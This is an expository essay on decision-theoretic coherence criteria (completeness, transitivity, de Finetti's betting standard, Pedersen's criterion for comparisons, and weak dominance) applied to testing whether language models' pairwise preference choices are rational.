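# Coherence Criteria for Testing Whether a Model's Pairwise Preferences Are Rational

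## What is being tested when a model chooses between pairs?

To learn what a language model values, researchers usually ask it to choose between two options at a time. (Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) They record its choices across many pairs and try to rank the options from best to worst. Often no single ranking fits all the choices. A coherence criterion is a standard for judging the choices in that case. It comes from decision theory, where economists and philosophers have long argued about which patterns of preference a rational chooser could have.

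In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) showed GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, pairs of people in the path of a runaway car and asked which one should be sacrificed. Over repeated questions, the model selected a male athlete (A) over a male executive (B), the executive over an old woman (C), and the old woman over the athlete. A person might give any one of these answers. If something is wrong, it is the combination, because whichever option we rank first, the model has picked another over it. Whether this is a fault or only untidy depends on what the answers commit the chooser to.

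### How the answers are collected

The usual format is the forced choice. A prompt describes two options, labels them, and tells the model to reply with only one label. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa et al., 2025) used this format to ask which of two states of the world a model would prefer. Models can favour an option just because of its place in the prompt, so researchers ask about each pair in both orders, repeat the question, and count how often the model chooses each option.

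Chawla and colleagues also used four wordings and drew the labels at random for each of the 1,225 pairs that 50 items make. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided the repetition by reading the probabilities of the two labels directly. They could do this because a language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text before it produces one.

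"Preference" here means a pattern in such choices, which is all a test on pairs needs. Chawla and colleagues write that a model behaves as if it had preference orderings, but make no claim about the mechanism. Wasson and colleagues say that treating the probability of a first fragment as a preference is an assumption. The human case is not settled either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* distinguishes preference as a judgment about which option is more desirable from preference as a disposition to choose.

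If the model chooses A over B in 70 answers out of 100, the tester still has to decide whether that counts as preferring A. Some apparent cycles will be only noise in the answers. The definitions assume that the tester already knows the result of each comparison.

### The basic relations

A chooser weakly prefers A to B when she judges A at least as good as B. In the tradition relevant here, this means she is willing to give up B for A. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, treat this as a commitment to honour a contract for that exchange. For example, someone who would trade a bus ticket for a train ticket weakly prefers the train ticket. We can then determine how A and B are related in her preferences by asking whether she weakly prefers A to B and whether she weakly prefers B to A.

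| Would she give up B for A? | Would she give up A for B? | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for A | A is two loaves of bread, B is one |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference | A and B are copies of the same newspaper |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for B | A is a cracked cup, B a sound one |
| No | No | Incomparability | A is the destruction of the pyramids at Giza, B the extinction of the giant panda |

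The example of the pyramids and the panda comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. People easily confuse incomparability with indifference, since in both cases the chooser prefers neither option. But an indifferent chooser will swap either option for the other, while a chooser who finds them incomparable will refuse both swaps. Forced choice hides both attitudes because the model has to pick one option.

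Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who can compare any two dishes on the menu has complete preferences over the menu. Preferences are transitive when a chooser who weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C. For example, if the diner weakly prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also weakly prefers tea to water.

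### Two ways to fail transitivity

Suppose the chooser weakly prefers A to B and B to C, but does not weakly prefer A to C. Her preferences then violate transitivity, whether or not she weakly prefers C to A.

She may also have no weak preference for C over A, in which case the third comparison is missing. She would trade water for coffee and coffee for tea, but has no view on tea against water. Her existing preferences don't conflict, and with only three options, adding a preference for tea over water would make them transitive.

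Or she may weakly prefer C to A. Since she does not weakly prefer A to C, that preference is strict, and her preferences form a cycle with a strict link, from A to C and back to A. To make her preferences transitive, she has to give up at least one of them, not just add comparisons.

When a model must choose from every pair and each choice counts as a strict preference, its choices can be incoherent only if they contain a cycle. Three options make three pairs and so eight possible sets of choices. Six are transitive, meaning they rank the options, and two are cycles, so a model answering by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. With more options, random answers are much less likely to be transitive. For the seven moral principles that Wasson and colleagues studied, only 5,040 (0.24%) of the 2,097,152 possible sets of choices are transitive.

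In one trio from their study, the options were a staff member talking over a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product. When asked which situation in each pair was morally worse, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 both gave intransitive answers in each presentation order. Pooling answers biased toward whichever situation came first therefore cannot explain the intransitivity here, though this does not rule out other effects of the prompt.

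### When a numerical ranking exists

Economists have cared so much about completeness and transitivity mostly because the two conditions together let us score the options. With finitely many options, a chooser's preferences are complete and transitive if and only if we can assign each option a number so that she weakly prefers A to B exactly when A's number is at least as high as B's. This result is standard, and the Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* present it as a reminder of first-year work.

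One direction follows directly from how numbers are ordered. If preferences follow numbers assigned to the options, they are complete because any two numbers can be compared. They are also transitive because if one number is at least as high as a second, and the second is at least as high as a third, then the first is at least as high as the third.

For the other direction, let each option's score be the number of options, itself included, that the chooser weakly prefers it to. Suppose she weakly prefers A to B. By transitivity, she also weakly prefers A to every option she weakly prefers B to, so A's score is at least as high as B's. Now suppose she does not weakly prefer A to B. By completeness, she weakly prefers B to A, so by transitivity every option counted in A's score is also counted in B's. B's score also counts B itself, which A's does not, so B scores strictly higher. A therefore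 scores at least as high as B exactly when she weakly prefers A to B.

By the same count, the athlete, the executive and the old woman each score two, one point for itself and one for the option it beats. This three-way tie contradicts every answer the model gave. No other set of scores can match the answers, because the scores would have to fall at each step around the circle and still return to the starting value.

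The numbers carry only order. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as scores of 100, 2 and 1.

### Why neither condition is a safe test of rationality

A chooser may be rational even if her preferences fit no numerical scale. Completeness is easier to give up than transitivity, because someone who knows that she likes A best of five options has no need to rank the other four, and comparing them takes effort. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, argues that preferences can guide a single decision even if they satisfy only postulates much weaker than completeness and transitivity.

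More effort would not always close a gap in a chooser's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that reflection would close in one particular way, gaps that the chooser could close in several ways, and gaps that she cannot close because she has no common basis for comparing the goods. Many decision theorists accept that a rational person may have gaps. The encyclopedia's decision-theory entry describes a weaker requirement, that she could fill them in without violating transitivity. On that view, a model that declined to rank the athlete against the executive would not have made a mistake merely by declining.

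Transitivity has more defenders, but some cases are awkward for it. Suppose a drinker has a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar, the next with one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she strictly prefers the first cup to the last. Each judgment looks reasonable, yet together they form a cycle containing one strict preference.

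George Schumm's example of boxes of Christmas ornaments produces a cycle of strict preferences. Each of three boxes holds a red, a green and a blue ball. The chooser prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the boxes equally attractive in the other two colours. Like the coffee example, this one involves intransitive indifference, even within a single colour. She finds the red balls in boxes 1 and 2 each as attractive as the one in box 3, yet she prefers box 1's red ball to box 2's.

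A defender of transitivity can reply that these cases involve real people, whose powers of taste and discrimination are limited, and not the ideal choosers the theory describes. The best-known positive argument for transitivity is the money pump, in which a trader charges someone with cyclic preferences a small fee for each swap she wants, until she holds what she started with and has less money. The argument assumes she will pay for every swap, and a critic can deny that.

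Even that argument does not apply when the intransitivity comes from a missing comparison. A more cautious coffee drinker might be indifferent between neighbouring cups but decline to compare the first with the last. Her preferences are also intransitive, but if she moves by small swaps from the unsweetened cup to the sweetest, she does not end up with a cup she considers worse. A test should therefore distinguish her from the drinker who strictly prefers the first cup.

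### States, gambles and dominance

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probability theorist, proposed another way to judge a set of commitments, which is to check whether accepting all of them together results in a loss. Pedersen and Alexander build on this idea to develop a theory of preference that does not assume that preferences are complete or transitive. However, we can total exchanges only if the options can be added together.

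Gambles can be added together and multiplied by numbers, as required. A gamble specifies a payoff in each of several states, which are ways the world might turn out. Exactly one state will occur. A coin toss has two states, heads and tails. With two states, we can write a gamble as a pair, so (3, 0) pays 3 on heads and nothing on tails, while (2, 2) pays 2 whatever happens. We add gambles state by state, so (3, 0) plus (0, 3) is (3, 3). Doubling (3, 0) gives (6, 0).

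Some gambles can be compared without judging how likely each state is. One gamble weakly dominates another when it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. It uniformly dominates the other when it is better in every state by at least some fixed positive amount. The table compares a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails with three certain payoffs. The first two comparisons follow Pedersen and Alexander.

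| Bet | Certain payoff | Advantage of the bet (heads, tails) | Does the bet dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | Weakly, but not uniformly |
| (1, −1) | (−2, −2) | (3, 1) | Weakly and uniformly |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | No |

With finitely many states, a gamble that is better in every state is also uniformly dominant, because it is better by at least the smallest of its advantages. With infinitely many states, it need not be uniformly dominant. If the advantages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the gamble is better in every state, but there is no fixed positive amount by which it is better in all of them.

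The payoffs are in units of value, not money, which matters when we add them. A cautious person offered a single choice might take a certain £4 over a bet that pays £9 on heads and nothing on tails. On another day she might take a certain £4 over a bet that pays £9 on tails and nothing on heads. If we add the two exchanges in pounds, she has given up a certain £9 for a certain £8. This hardly shows bad judgment on either day, because what £4 is worth to her depends on what else she will receive. Pedersen and Alexander therefore presume a linear scale of utility, fixed in advance, on which one more unit counts the same whatever the total. This is a substantial presumption for a language model. A ranking of its choices cannot determine the scale, since utilities of 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as utilities of 100, 2 and 1. Writing sums of money into the prompt does not determine it either.

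## What does the coherence criterion say?

When payoffs are on a linear scale, we can add up the payoffs from everything a chooser has agreed to and find her net gain or loss. De Finetti did this for someone who puts a price on every gamble. The coherence criterion applies the same method to someone who only compares gambles in pairs, and it is easier to follow after seeing the version with prices.

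### De Finetti's betting game

A bookmaker posts a price for each gamble in some collection. She must regard each price as fair, meaning she will either buy or sell the gamble at that price. An opponent then chooses which gambles to trade, the direction of each trade and the quantity. Seidenfeld (2007), in *Decision Theories for Some IPs*, writes P(X) for the price of a gamble X and β for the stake, so the bookmaker's gain from one trade is β[X − P(X)]. She buys two units of X if β is 2 and sells two if β is −2.

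The opponent may combine any finite number of trades. The prices are incoherent if some combination makes the bookmaker lose more than a fixed positive amount in every state. In an exercise from SIPTA's *Dominance and de Finetti's Coherence* (2022), teaching notes from a society for research on imprecise probability, a bookmaker prices a bet on an event at 0.4 and a bet against it at 0.7. Each bet pays 1 if it wins. If the opponent sells her one of each, she pays 1.1 and collects 1 whether or not the event happens, so she loses 0.1. If her prices were 0.4 and 0.5, the opponent could buy both bets from her for 0.9 and collect 1. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices sum to 1.

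De Finetti asks the bookmaker to accept only stakes small enough that she is willing to bear the possible losses. If her prices are incoherent, small stakes don't prevent a sure loss. An opponent who divides every stake by a hundred still wins in every state, just a hundredth as much.

De Finetti proved that prices for gambles with bounded payoffs are coherent if and only if they are all expected values under the same finitely additive probability. A gamble's expected value is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities of the states. A probability is finitely additive if, for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

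One half of the theorem has a short proof. If the prices are expected values, every trade has an expected gain of zero, and so does every finite combination of trades. A combination that lost more than 0.1 in every state would have an expected gain below −0.1, so no such combination exists.

For the other half, we have to find the probabilities. With two states, we can plot the bookmaker's gain on heads against her gain on tails. If she prices a bet on heads at 0.4, buying one unit gains her (0.6, −0.4), and varying the stake traces a straight line through that point and the origin. The line never enters the quarter of the plane where both gains are negative. The direction at right angles to it, (0.4, 0.6), gives the probabilities of heads and tails. If she also prices a bet on tails at 0.7, she adds a line through (−0.7, 0.3). The opponent can then combine trades from the two lines to reach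 any point in the plane, including points where the bookmaker loses on both heads and tails. With more states, a separating hyperplane theorem replaces the graph.

### Prices the bookmaker has not posted

Suppose a customer asks the bookmaker to price a gamble that is not on her list. De Finetti's Fundamental Theorem of Prevision ("prevision" is his word for a fair price) gives the range of prices she can add while staying coherent. The bottom of the range is the highest price among combinations of her priced gambles that pay no more than the new gamble in any state. The top is the lowest price among combinations that pay at least as much as the new gamble in every state.

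Seidenfeld and SIPTA both illustrate this with a die. The bookmaker has priced four bets, each paying 1 if it wins.

| The bet wins if the die shows | Price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 |
| 3 or 6 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 or 4 | 1/2 |

These prices are what anyone would post for a fair die, but they don't determine the price of a bet on 6, which can coherently be anything from 0 to 1/3. The same is true of a bet on 4. A bet on "4 or 6", however, must cost exactly 1/3. The last two bets in the table cost the same and differ only in that one has 3 where the other has 4, so 3 and 4 must have the same price. "4 or 6" must therefore cost the same as "3 or 6". A die has 64 possible events, and by SIPTA's count the four posted prices determine the prices of only 24. The bookmaker can be coherent without pricing the rest. If she then prices 6 at 0.1, she must price 4 at 1/3 − 0.1, or about 0.23.

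Later theorists let the bookmaker post one price at which she will buy a gamble and a higher one at which she will sell it. These prices are coherent if and only if there is a convex set of probabilities for which each buying price is the gamble's lowest expected value and each selling price is its highest. The gap between the two prices lets her express uncertainty. But she must still give numbers for every gamble, and a language model that answers "A" or "B" doesn't give any.

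### The criterion for comparisons

Pedersen published a criterion for bare comparisons in 2014. Pedersen and Alexander restate it, using f ≿ g to mean that the chooser weakly prefers gamble f to gamble g, and so would give up g to receive f. A tester selects finitely many of the chooser's recorded comparisons, f₁ ≿ g₁ to fₙ ≿ gₙ, and gives each a positive multiplier, c₁ to cₙ. The multiplier is the number of times the chooser makes that exchange, and it need not be a whole number.

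| Condition | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | fᵢ ≿ gᵢ for each i | She has agreed to every exchange |
| No gain | c₁g₁ + … + cₙgₙ ≥ c₁f₁ + … + cₙfₙ | In every state, she gives up at least as much as she receives |
| Strict preference | for some k, the record lacks gₖ ≿ fₖ | She strictly preferred what she received in at least one exchange |
| Dominated total | c₁g₁ + … + cₙgₙ > c₁f₁ + … + cₙfₙ | What she gives up weakly dominates what she receives |

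Her comparisons are incoherent if some selection meets both the agreement and no-gain conditions and also involves a strict preference or a dominated total. Otherwise, they are coherent.

Agreeing to trades that bring no gain is not enough by itself to show a fault. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles can swap one for the other and back again without gaining anything or expecting to.

The definition does not specify which kind of dominance the last condition uses. With uniform dominance, the definition yields de Finetti's standard for a chooser who prices every gamble. The table uses weak dominance, which gives a stricter standard.

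The multipliers matter because some conflicts appear only when the exchanges are made in the right proportion. Suppose a chooser strictly prefers (1, 0) to (0, 2), and (0, 3) to (2, 0). If she makes each exchange once, she gives up (2, 2) and receives (1, 3), which is worse on heads and better on tails. If she trades (0, 2) for (1, 0) twice and makes the other exchange once, she gives up (2, 4) and receives (2, 3), which is the same on heads and worse on tails. Her preferences conflict because the first makes sense only if heads is more than twice as likely as tails, and the second only if heads is less than one and a half times as likely.

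When there are infinitely many states, it can matter whether the multipliers are limited to fractions. Pedersen and Alexander construct two gambles such that the chooser prefers nothing to either gamble, and these two preferences conflict only when the ratio of the multipliers is one particular irrational number, so a tester who tried only fractions would never find the conflict.

### One failure of each kind

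Here is a chooser whose fault lies in a strict preference. The payoffs are again for heads and tails.

| Her judgment | She gives up | She receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly prefers (3, 0) to (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Weakly prefers (1, 4) to (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Total | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

She ends up with exactly what she started with, although she thought one exchange made her better off and neither made her worse off. Her preferences conflict because (4, 1) is (3, 0) with one unit added in each state, and (1, 4) is (0, 3) with the same addition. She favours the bet on heads, but no longer does once both bets include this guaranteed unit.

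A chooser can also fail without any strict preference.

| Her judgment | She gives up | She receives |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Indifferent between (0, 2) and (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Total | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

Each exchange looks reasonable on its own. For example, a person who thinks tails is very likely might accept the swap in the top row. But if she accepts both exchanges, she loses one unit whichever way the coin lands.

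Neither record contains a cycle with a strict link. Such cycles are always incoherent, because following one all the way round returns every gamble the chooser gave up. But these examples show that testing only for such cycles would miss some incoherent choosers.

A well-known case of this sort is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which SIPTA describes. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. A cautious chooser ranks options by the lowest expected payoff that the unknown mixture allows. She therefore prefers a £1,000 prize on red to the same prize on green, because there may be no green balls. She also prefers the prize on "green or blue" to the prize on "red or blue", because the first has 60 certain winning balls and the second only 30. Through the two exchanges she receives bets on red and on "green or blue", which together pay exactly one prize whichever ball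 is drawn. She gives up bets on green and on "red or blue", which together pay the same. Because both preferences are strict, she is incoherent. She would have been coherent if she had declined to compare either pair, since the criterion allows doubts about the urn to show up as missing preferences but not as these strict preferences.

The criterion also assumes that the chooser's decision does not affect which state occurs. SIPTA's notes compare an act that pays £300 or £100, depending on the state, with one that pays £400 or £200. The second pays more in both states. But if choosing the first act brings about the state where it pays £300, and choosing the second brings about the state where it pays £200, a sensible person chooses the first. This problem does not arise for de Finetti's bookmaker, because she can decline to bet and get nothing in every state, and a certain loss is worse than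 that whichever state her bets bring about.

### When the tester never asked the reverse question

Under this definition, a comparison is strict whenever the record lacks its reverse, whether the chooser refused the reverse exchange or was never offered it.

Suppose a tester offers someone a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, and then offers her the opposite bet. She thinks the coin is fair and would accept either. Together, the two bets pay nothing in every state, and she gave up nothing for them, so she is not harmed. But the tester has recorded only that she weakly prefers (1, −1) to (0, 0) and (−1, 1) to (0, 0). Without the reverse comparisons, both preferences count as strict and the record is incoherent. Pedersen and Alexander point out that the record is coherent only if it shows that she is indifferent between each bet and nothing. To establish that, the tester would also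 have to ask whether she would give up each bet for nothing.

*Comparative Probability Orderings* (Regoli, 1998), a survey of work on qualitative judgments of probability and value, uses one list for weak comparisons and another for those that the judge has declared strict. An expert who has not decided whether one event is less likely than another or equally likely can then enter the pair on the weak list only. Under this convention, the record of the two coin bets is consistent. Pedersen and Alexander's convention needs only one list, but it is safe only if the tester has asked about every pair in both directions.

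### What the chooser no longer has to supply

In Pedersen and Alexander's reconstruction, de Finetti's theory requires that the chooser's gambles have bounded payoffs, that she can compare any two of them, and that for each gamble there is a guaranteed payoff she regards as exactly as good. The last requirement means she has a price for every gamble. The new definition requires none of these three conditions. It doesn't require transitivity either, which de Finetti's bookmaker satisfies automatically by ranking gambles according to numerical prices.

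Preferences can be coherent without being complete or transitive, and without putting a price on any gamble. For example, someone may strictly prefer (2, 2) to (3, 0) and (3, 0) to (0, 3), but have no view on (2, 2) against (0, 3). If heads has probability 0.6, the three gambles have expected values of 2, 1.8 and 1.2, so each exchange she has agreed to raises her expected value, and so does any combination of them. A combination that left her no better off in any state could not raise her expected value, so no such combination exists and her preferences are coherent.

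The coherence criterion works on any collection of gambles, so a tester who has asked about twelve unrelated gambles can apply it to just those twelve. Theories of comparative probability, by contrast, often assume a judge who ranks every event she can build from others. If she considers "rain" and "wind", she also considers "rain or wind" and "no rain".

Payoffs without an upper limit are harder to handle. In the St. Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the gamble pays 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so no finite price is fair. Seidenfeld therefore allows an infinite price, which commits the bookmaker to buying the gamble at any finite price the opponent names. We need no special rule for comparisons, because the chooser can prefer the gamble to every guaranteed payoff.

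Unbounded payoffs have an odd consequence, however. Call the St. Petersburg gamble Z, and toss one more fair coin. Let X pay twice what Z pays if the extra coin lands heads, and 2 if it lands tails. Let Y do the reverse. X, Y and Z each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on, so it seems obvious that a reasonable person could be indifferent among them. But in every state X and Y together pay exactly 2 more than two units of Z, so someone who trades X for Z and Y for Z loses 2 for certain. A coherent chooser therefore cannot be indifferent among all three, even though they offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Seidenfeld regards this as a problem for expected utility theory, in which a gamble's value depends only on its payoffs and their probabilities. A tester can avoid the problem by keeping the payoffs bounded.

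### Why a coherent record can always be completed

Pedersen and Alexander's main theorem about coherence has three parts. The most important for testing is that any coherent set of comparisons on one collection of gambles extends to a coherent and complete set on any larger collection. The extension keeps every original comparison, and every strict preference stays strict.

We can see why by filling one gap at a time. Suppose the record does not compare A with B. Adding a strict preference for A can cause incoherence only if the chooser's existing commitments already lead from A to B, meaning that she can start with A, make exchanges she has agreed to, in suitable amounts, and end up with something no better than B in any state. Adding a strict preference for B instead can cause incoherence only if her commitments lead from B to A.

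If both attempts fail, we record indifference. This could make the record incoherent only if one of the routes between A and B included a strict preference or an outright loss. But then she could go out by that route and back by another, returning to her starting point with the strict preference or the loss along the way. Since every exchange involved was in the original record, that record would already have been incoherent. So at least one of the three ways to fill the gap is always safe, and the same argument applies to the next gap. For infinite collections, Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for such constructions, shows that the process can be completed.

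Once every gap is filled, the chooser's preferences are transitive. Suppose she weakly prefers A to B and B to C. Since her preferences are now complete, she either weakly prefers A to C or strictly prefers C to A. If she strictly preferred C to A, she could give up B for A, C for B and A for C. She would get back everything she gave up, yet one of the trades would be a strict improvement. That is incoherent, so she weakly prefers A to C.

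A record is coherent exactly when a complete coherent ordering could have produced it, which is the argument for dropping completeness and transitivity as separate tests. A coherent record can break transitivity only because a comparison is missing, and the missing comparisons can be supplied in a way that makes the record an ordering. Conversely, if a record is part of a complete coherent ordering that keeps its strict preferences strict, the record is coherent, because any faulty combination of its exchanges would also be faulty in the ordering.

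This requires more than that the chooser can fill her gaps without violating transitivity. In the first example of failure, the four gambles can be ranked (1, 4), (4, 1), (3, 0), (0, 3), from best to worst. This ranking is transitive, fits both of her judgments and never puts a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it. She still fails, because no ranking that fits her judgments also respects addition.

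The theorem shows that gaps in a chooser's preferences need not lead to a loss, so in a test the gaps themselves are not evidence against her. This is less persuasive to someone who thinks a rational chooser must have a view on every pair, since that person may never have claimed that gaps lead to a loss. The theorem also doesn't show that the chooser secretly has the completed ordering. The bookmaker with no price for a 6 could consistently adopt any price from 0 to 1/3, and her posted prices don't favour any one of them. A completion may even have her accept an exchange that she considered and refused.

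### What complete coherent preferences look like

The other two parts of the theorem apply to a complete and transitive ranking of a linear space of gambles that includes every certain payoff. A linear space is a collection that contains the sum of any two of its gambles and every multiple of each gamble.

On such a space, the ranking is coherent if and only if it respects addition, scaling and dominance. If a chooser prefers (3, 0) to (2, 2), she must also prefer (4, 1) to (3, 3) to respect addition, and (6, 0) to (4, 4) to respect scaling. To respect dominance, she must strictly prefer a gamble to any other gamble it dominates.

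These are also exactly the rankings that expected values can represent. Each gamble gets a value, and the chooser weakly prefers f to g if and only if the value of f is at least as high as the value of g. A certain payoff of 1 has the value 1, the value of a sum is the sum of the values, and a gamble has a higher value than any gamble it dominates. De Finetti proved a similar result for prices, but here the values may include infinitesimals, which are positive quantities smaller than every ordinary positive number.

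Ordinary numbers cannot always represent coherent preferences. Suppose a coin might land on its edge, and a chooser prefers a bet that pays 1 if it lands flat to a bet that pays n if it lands on its edge, however large n is. She also prefers a free bet on the edge to nothing, since it might pay. If the edge had an ordinary positive probability, the bet on it would be worth more than the bet on flat for a large enough n. If the edge had probability zero, a free bet on it would be worth nothing. Her preferences are still coherent, because the edge can have an infinitesimal probability ε. The bet on flat is then worth 1 − ε and the bet on the edge is worth nε, which is positive but smaller than 1 − ε for every positive whole number n.

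Pedersen and Alexander build the values as power series in ε. The larger of two values is the one with the larger coefficient at the first term where they differ, starting with the ordinary number. The ordinary number is 1 in 1 − ε and 0 in nε, so 1 − ε is larger, and the terms in ε don't affect the comparison.

A tester will not need infinitesimals in practice. The coin example requires them because the chooser has infinitely many preferences, one for each n. If the record stopped at n = 1,000, an ordinary probability of 1 in 2,000 for the edge would fit it. Regoli reports that for any finite set of gambles, each with finitely many possible payoffs, conditions of this kind guarantee an ordinary probability that agrees with every weak and strict comparison.

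### Where the criterion came from

De Finetti proposed his betting standard in 1931 and again in *La prévision* (1937). In 1931 he also proposed axioms for comparative judgments, which say that one event is no more probable than another. The axioms required these judgments to be complete and transitive. They also required the comparison between two events to stay the same when an event that overlaps with neither is added to both. He hoped to derive numerical probability from such judgments, and he did so by also assuming that, for any number n, the judge can divide the possibilities into n equally likely events.

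Without that assumption, a ranking can satisfy the axioms and still agree with no probability. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg constructed such a ranking of the events on six elementary states. Checking comparisons two or three at a time is therefore not enough, even when they are complete and transitive. Kraft and his colleagues gave a condition on sums of arbitrarily many comparisons, and Dana Scott gave an equivalent one in 1964.

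*Coherent Preferences* (Buehler, 1976) extended coherence from events to preferences among gambles in general. Buehler called a set of preferences incoherent if reversing some of them would raise the chooser's utility by at least a fixed amount in every state. The chooser who was indifferent between (2, 0) and (0, 1), and between (0, 2) and (1, 0), is incoherent because she would gain one unit in either state by exchanging (0, 1) for (2, 0) and (1, 0) for (0, 2). Buehler used separating hyperplane theorems to show that coherent preferences always fit some probability distribution.

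Much of Pedersen's criterion was already in place by the time of Regoli's survey. In the version for strict comparisons that she traces to Kraft and his colleagues, any combination of exchanges that includes a strict preference must leave the chooser better off in at least one state. Pedersen requires the same of such combinations. Louis Narens had shown in 1974 that, for infinite collections, this condition guarantees a representation with infinitesimals. Pedersen's criterion combines these ideas and applies to any collection of gambles, bounded or not. *Formal Power Series Representations* gives the full proof that the values can be power series, and *When no price is right* (2022) extends the approach to preferences that are conditional on an event. Unlike Buehler, Pedersen counts weakly dominated totals as losses, not only uniformly dominated ones.

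## Why should the criterion respect weak dominance?

Coherence comes in different grades, depending on which kind of dominance makes a combination of exchanges faulty. De Finetti forbade only combinations that lose at least some fixed amount in every state. A stricter standard forbids any combination that loses in every state, even if the losses get arbitrarily close to zero. The strictest uses weak dominance and forbids any combination that loses in some state and gains in none. Pedersen and Alexander prove their extension theorem for all three, so under any of them a coherent chooser can fill the gaps in her preferences and remain coherent.

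### Where the grades disagree

Two examples distinguish the grades. In the first, a chooser is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 0). In the second, there are infinitely many states, n = 1, 2, 3, ..., and she is indifferent between nothing and a gamble that pays 1/n in state n.

| Grade | Forbidden loss | (1, 0) against (0, 0) | 1/n in state n against nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform dominance | At least a fixed amount in every state | Allowed | Allowed |
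| Better in every state | Some amount in every state | Allowed | Condemned |
| Weak dominance | Some amount in at least one state, with no gain in any | Condemned | Condemned |

If (1, 0) is a ticket that pays 1 on heads, the first chooser would give it away for nothing, losing 1 on heads and nothing on tails. Her indifference makes sense if she gives heads a probability of zero. A chooser who strictly preferred having no ticket would fail all three grades, because a strict preference that brings no gain in any state is a fault. The grades can therefore disagree only about combinations in which the chooser is indifferent about every exchange.

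The second case is a lottery in which every positive whole number has the same chance of winning. That chance must be zero, because if it were positive, the chances of enough numbers would add up to more than one. Now consider a gamble that pays 1/n if the number n wins. For any N, the chance that one of the first N numbers wins is zero, and the gamble pays less than 1/N on every later number. Its expected value is therefore less than 1/N for every N, so it must be zero. The fair price of the gamble is then zero, even though it is certain to pay something.

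De Finetti chose uniform dominance to permit finitely additive probabilities like this one. If the chooser had to avoid a loss in every state, she could still give each number a chance of zero, but she could not put an ordinary price on the gamble, because a price of zero would be forbidden and any positive price would be too high.

### The case for the strictest grade

Suppose someone holds a ticket that pays 1 if a coin lands on its edge and costs nothing to keep. If she is indifferent between the ticket and nothing, she will give it to anyone who asks. She gains nothing in any state by giving it away, and she is worse off if the coin lands on its edge.

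In *Coherence and the axioms of confirmation* (1955), Abner Shimony proposed a betting standard that rules this out. Under his definition, quoted in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), a bettor's rates are strictly incoherent if some choice of stakes exposes her to a possible loss with no chance of a gain. John Kemeny called the standard "strict fairness", and most people now call it "strict coherence".

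The ticket holder might reply that she is certain the coin won't land on its edge, so she is giving away nothing. This reply has some force, though de Finetti's bookmaker couldn't make it, because she suffers a sure loss whatever she believes. But if the ticket holder thinks the edge is impossible, it should not be on the list of states. Without it, the ticket pays nothing in every state, and she is right to be indifferent. If she agrees that the coin might land on its edge, she is treating a possible payment as if it could not happen.

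Assigning an event probability zero also prevents us from updating on it if it happens, because updating requires dividing by the event's probability. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, notes that this apparently minor problem is important in game theory, especially for strategic reasoning in games with several moves. A player may have to decide what she would do after a move to which she had assigned probability zero.

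The stricter standard requires regularity, the condition that every possible event has positive probability. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hajek argues that none of the usual defences of regularity succeeds. He also argues that regularity conflicts with how Bayesian decision theory treats rational action, where a chooser has numerical degrees of belief and should maximise expected value. He considers separate versions of regularity for logical and metaphysical possibility. A defender has to choose between them or offer another, because whether the ticket holder must keep her ticket depends on what counts as possible.

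Respecting weak dominance demands less of someone who only compares gambles than the term "regularity" suggests. Since the criterion allows gaps in her preferences, she can decline to compare having the ticket with having nothing and still be coherent, even if she then turns down a free ticket. This makes weak dominance easier to accept here than in a theory that requires a number for every event.

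### What weak dominance costs in ordinary numbers

Shimony wrote about degrees of confirmation, meaning how strongly it is rational to believe a hypothesis given the evidence. In his stronger set of axioms, a hypothesis has degree 1 if and only if the evidence logically implies it. A bookmaker following this rule may set the price of a bet at its full prize only if the bet is certain to win. If she paid 1 for a bet that pays 1 and might lose, she could lose money but never make a profit. Likewise, she may set a price of zero only on a bet that cannot win.

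With finitely many states, giving every state a positive probability is also enough. A combination of trades that might lose and could not gain would then have a negative expected value, which cannot happen when the bookmaker's prices are expected values.

Infinite sets are harder, as Shimony pointed out. If we can number the states, we can give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all positive and add up to one. But this makes some states more likely than others, which rules out a lottery where every whole number has the same chance.

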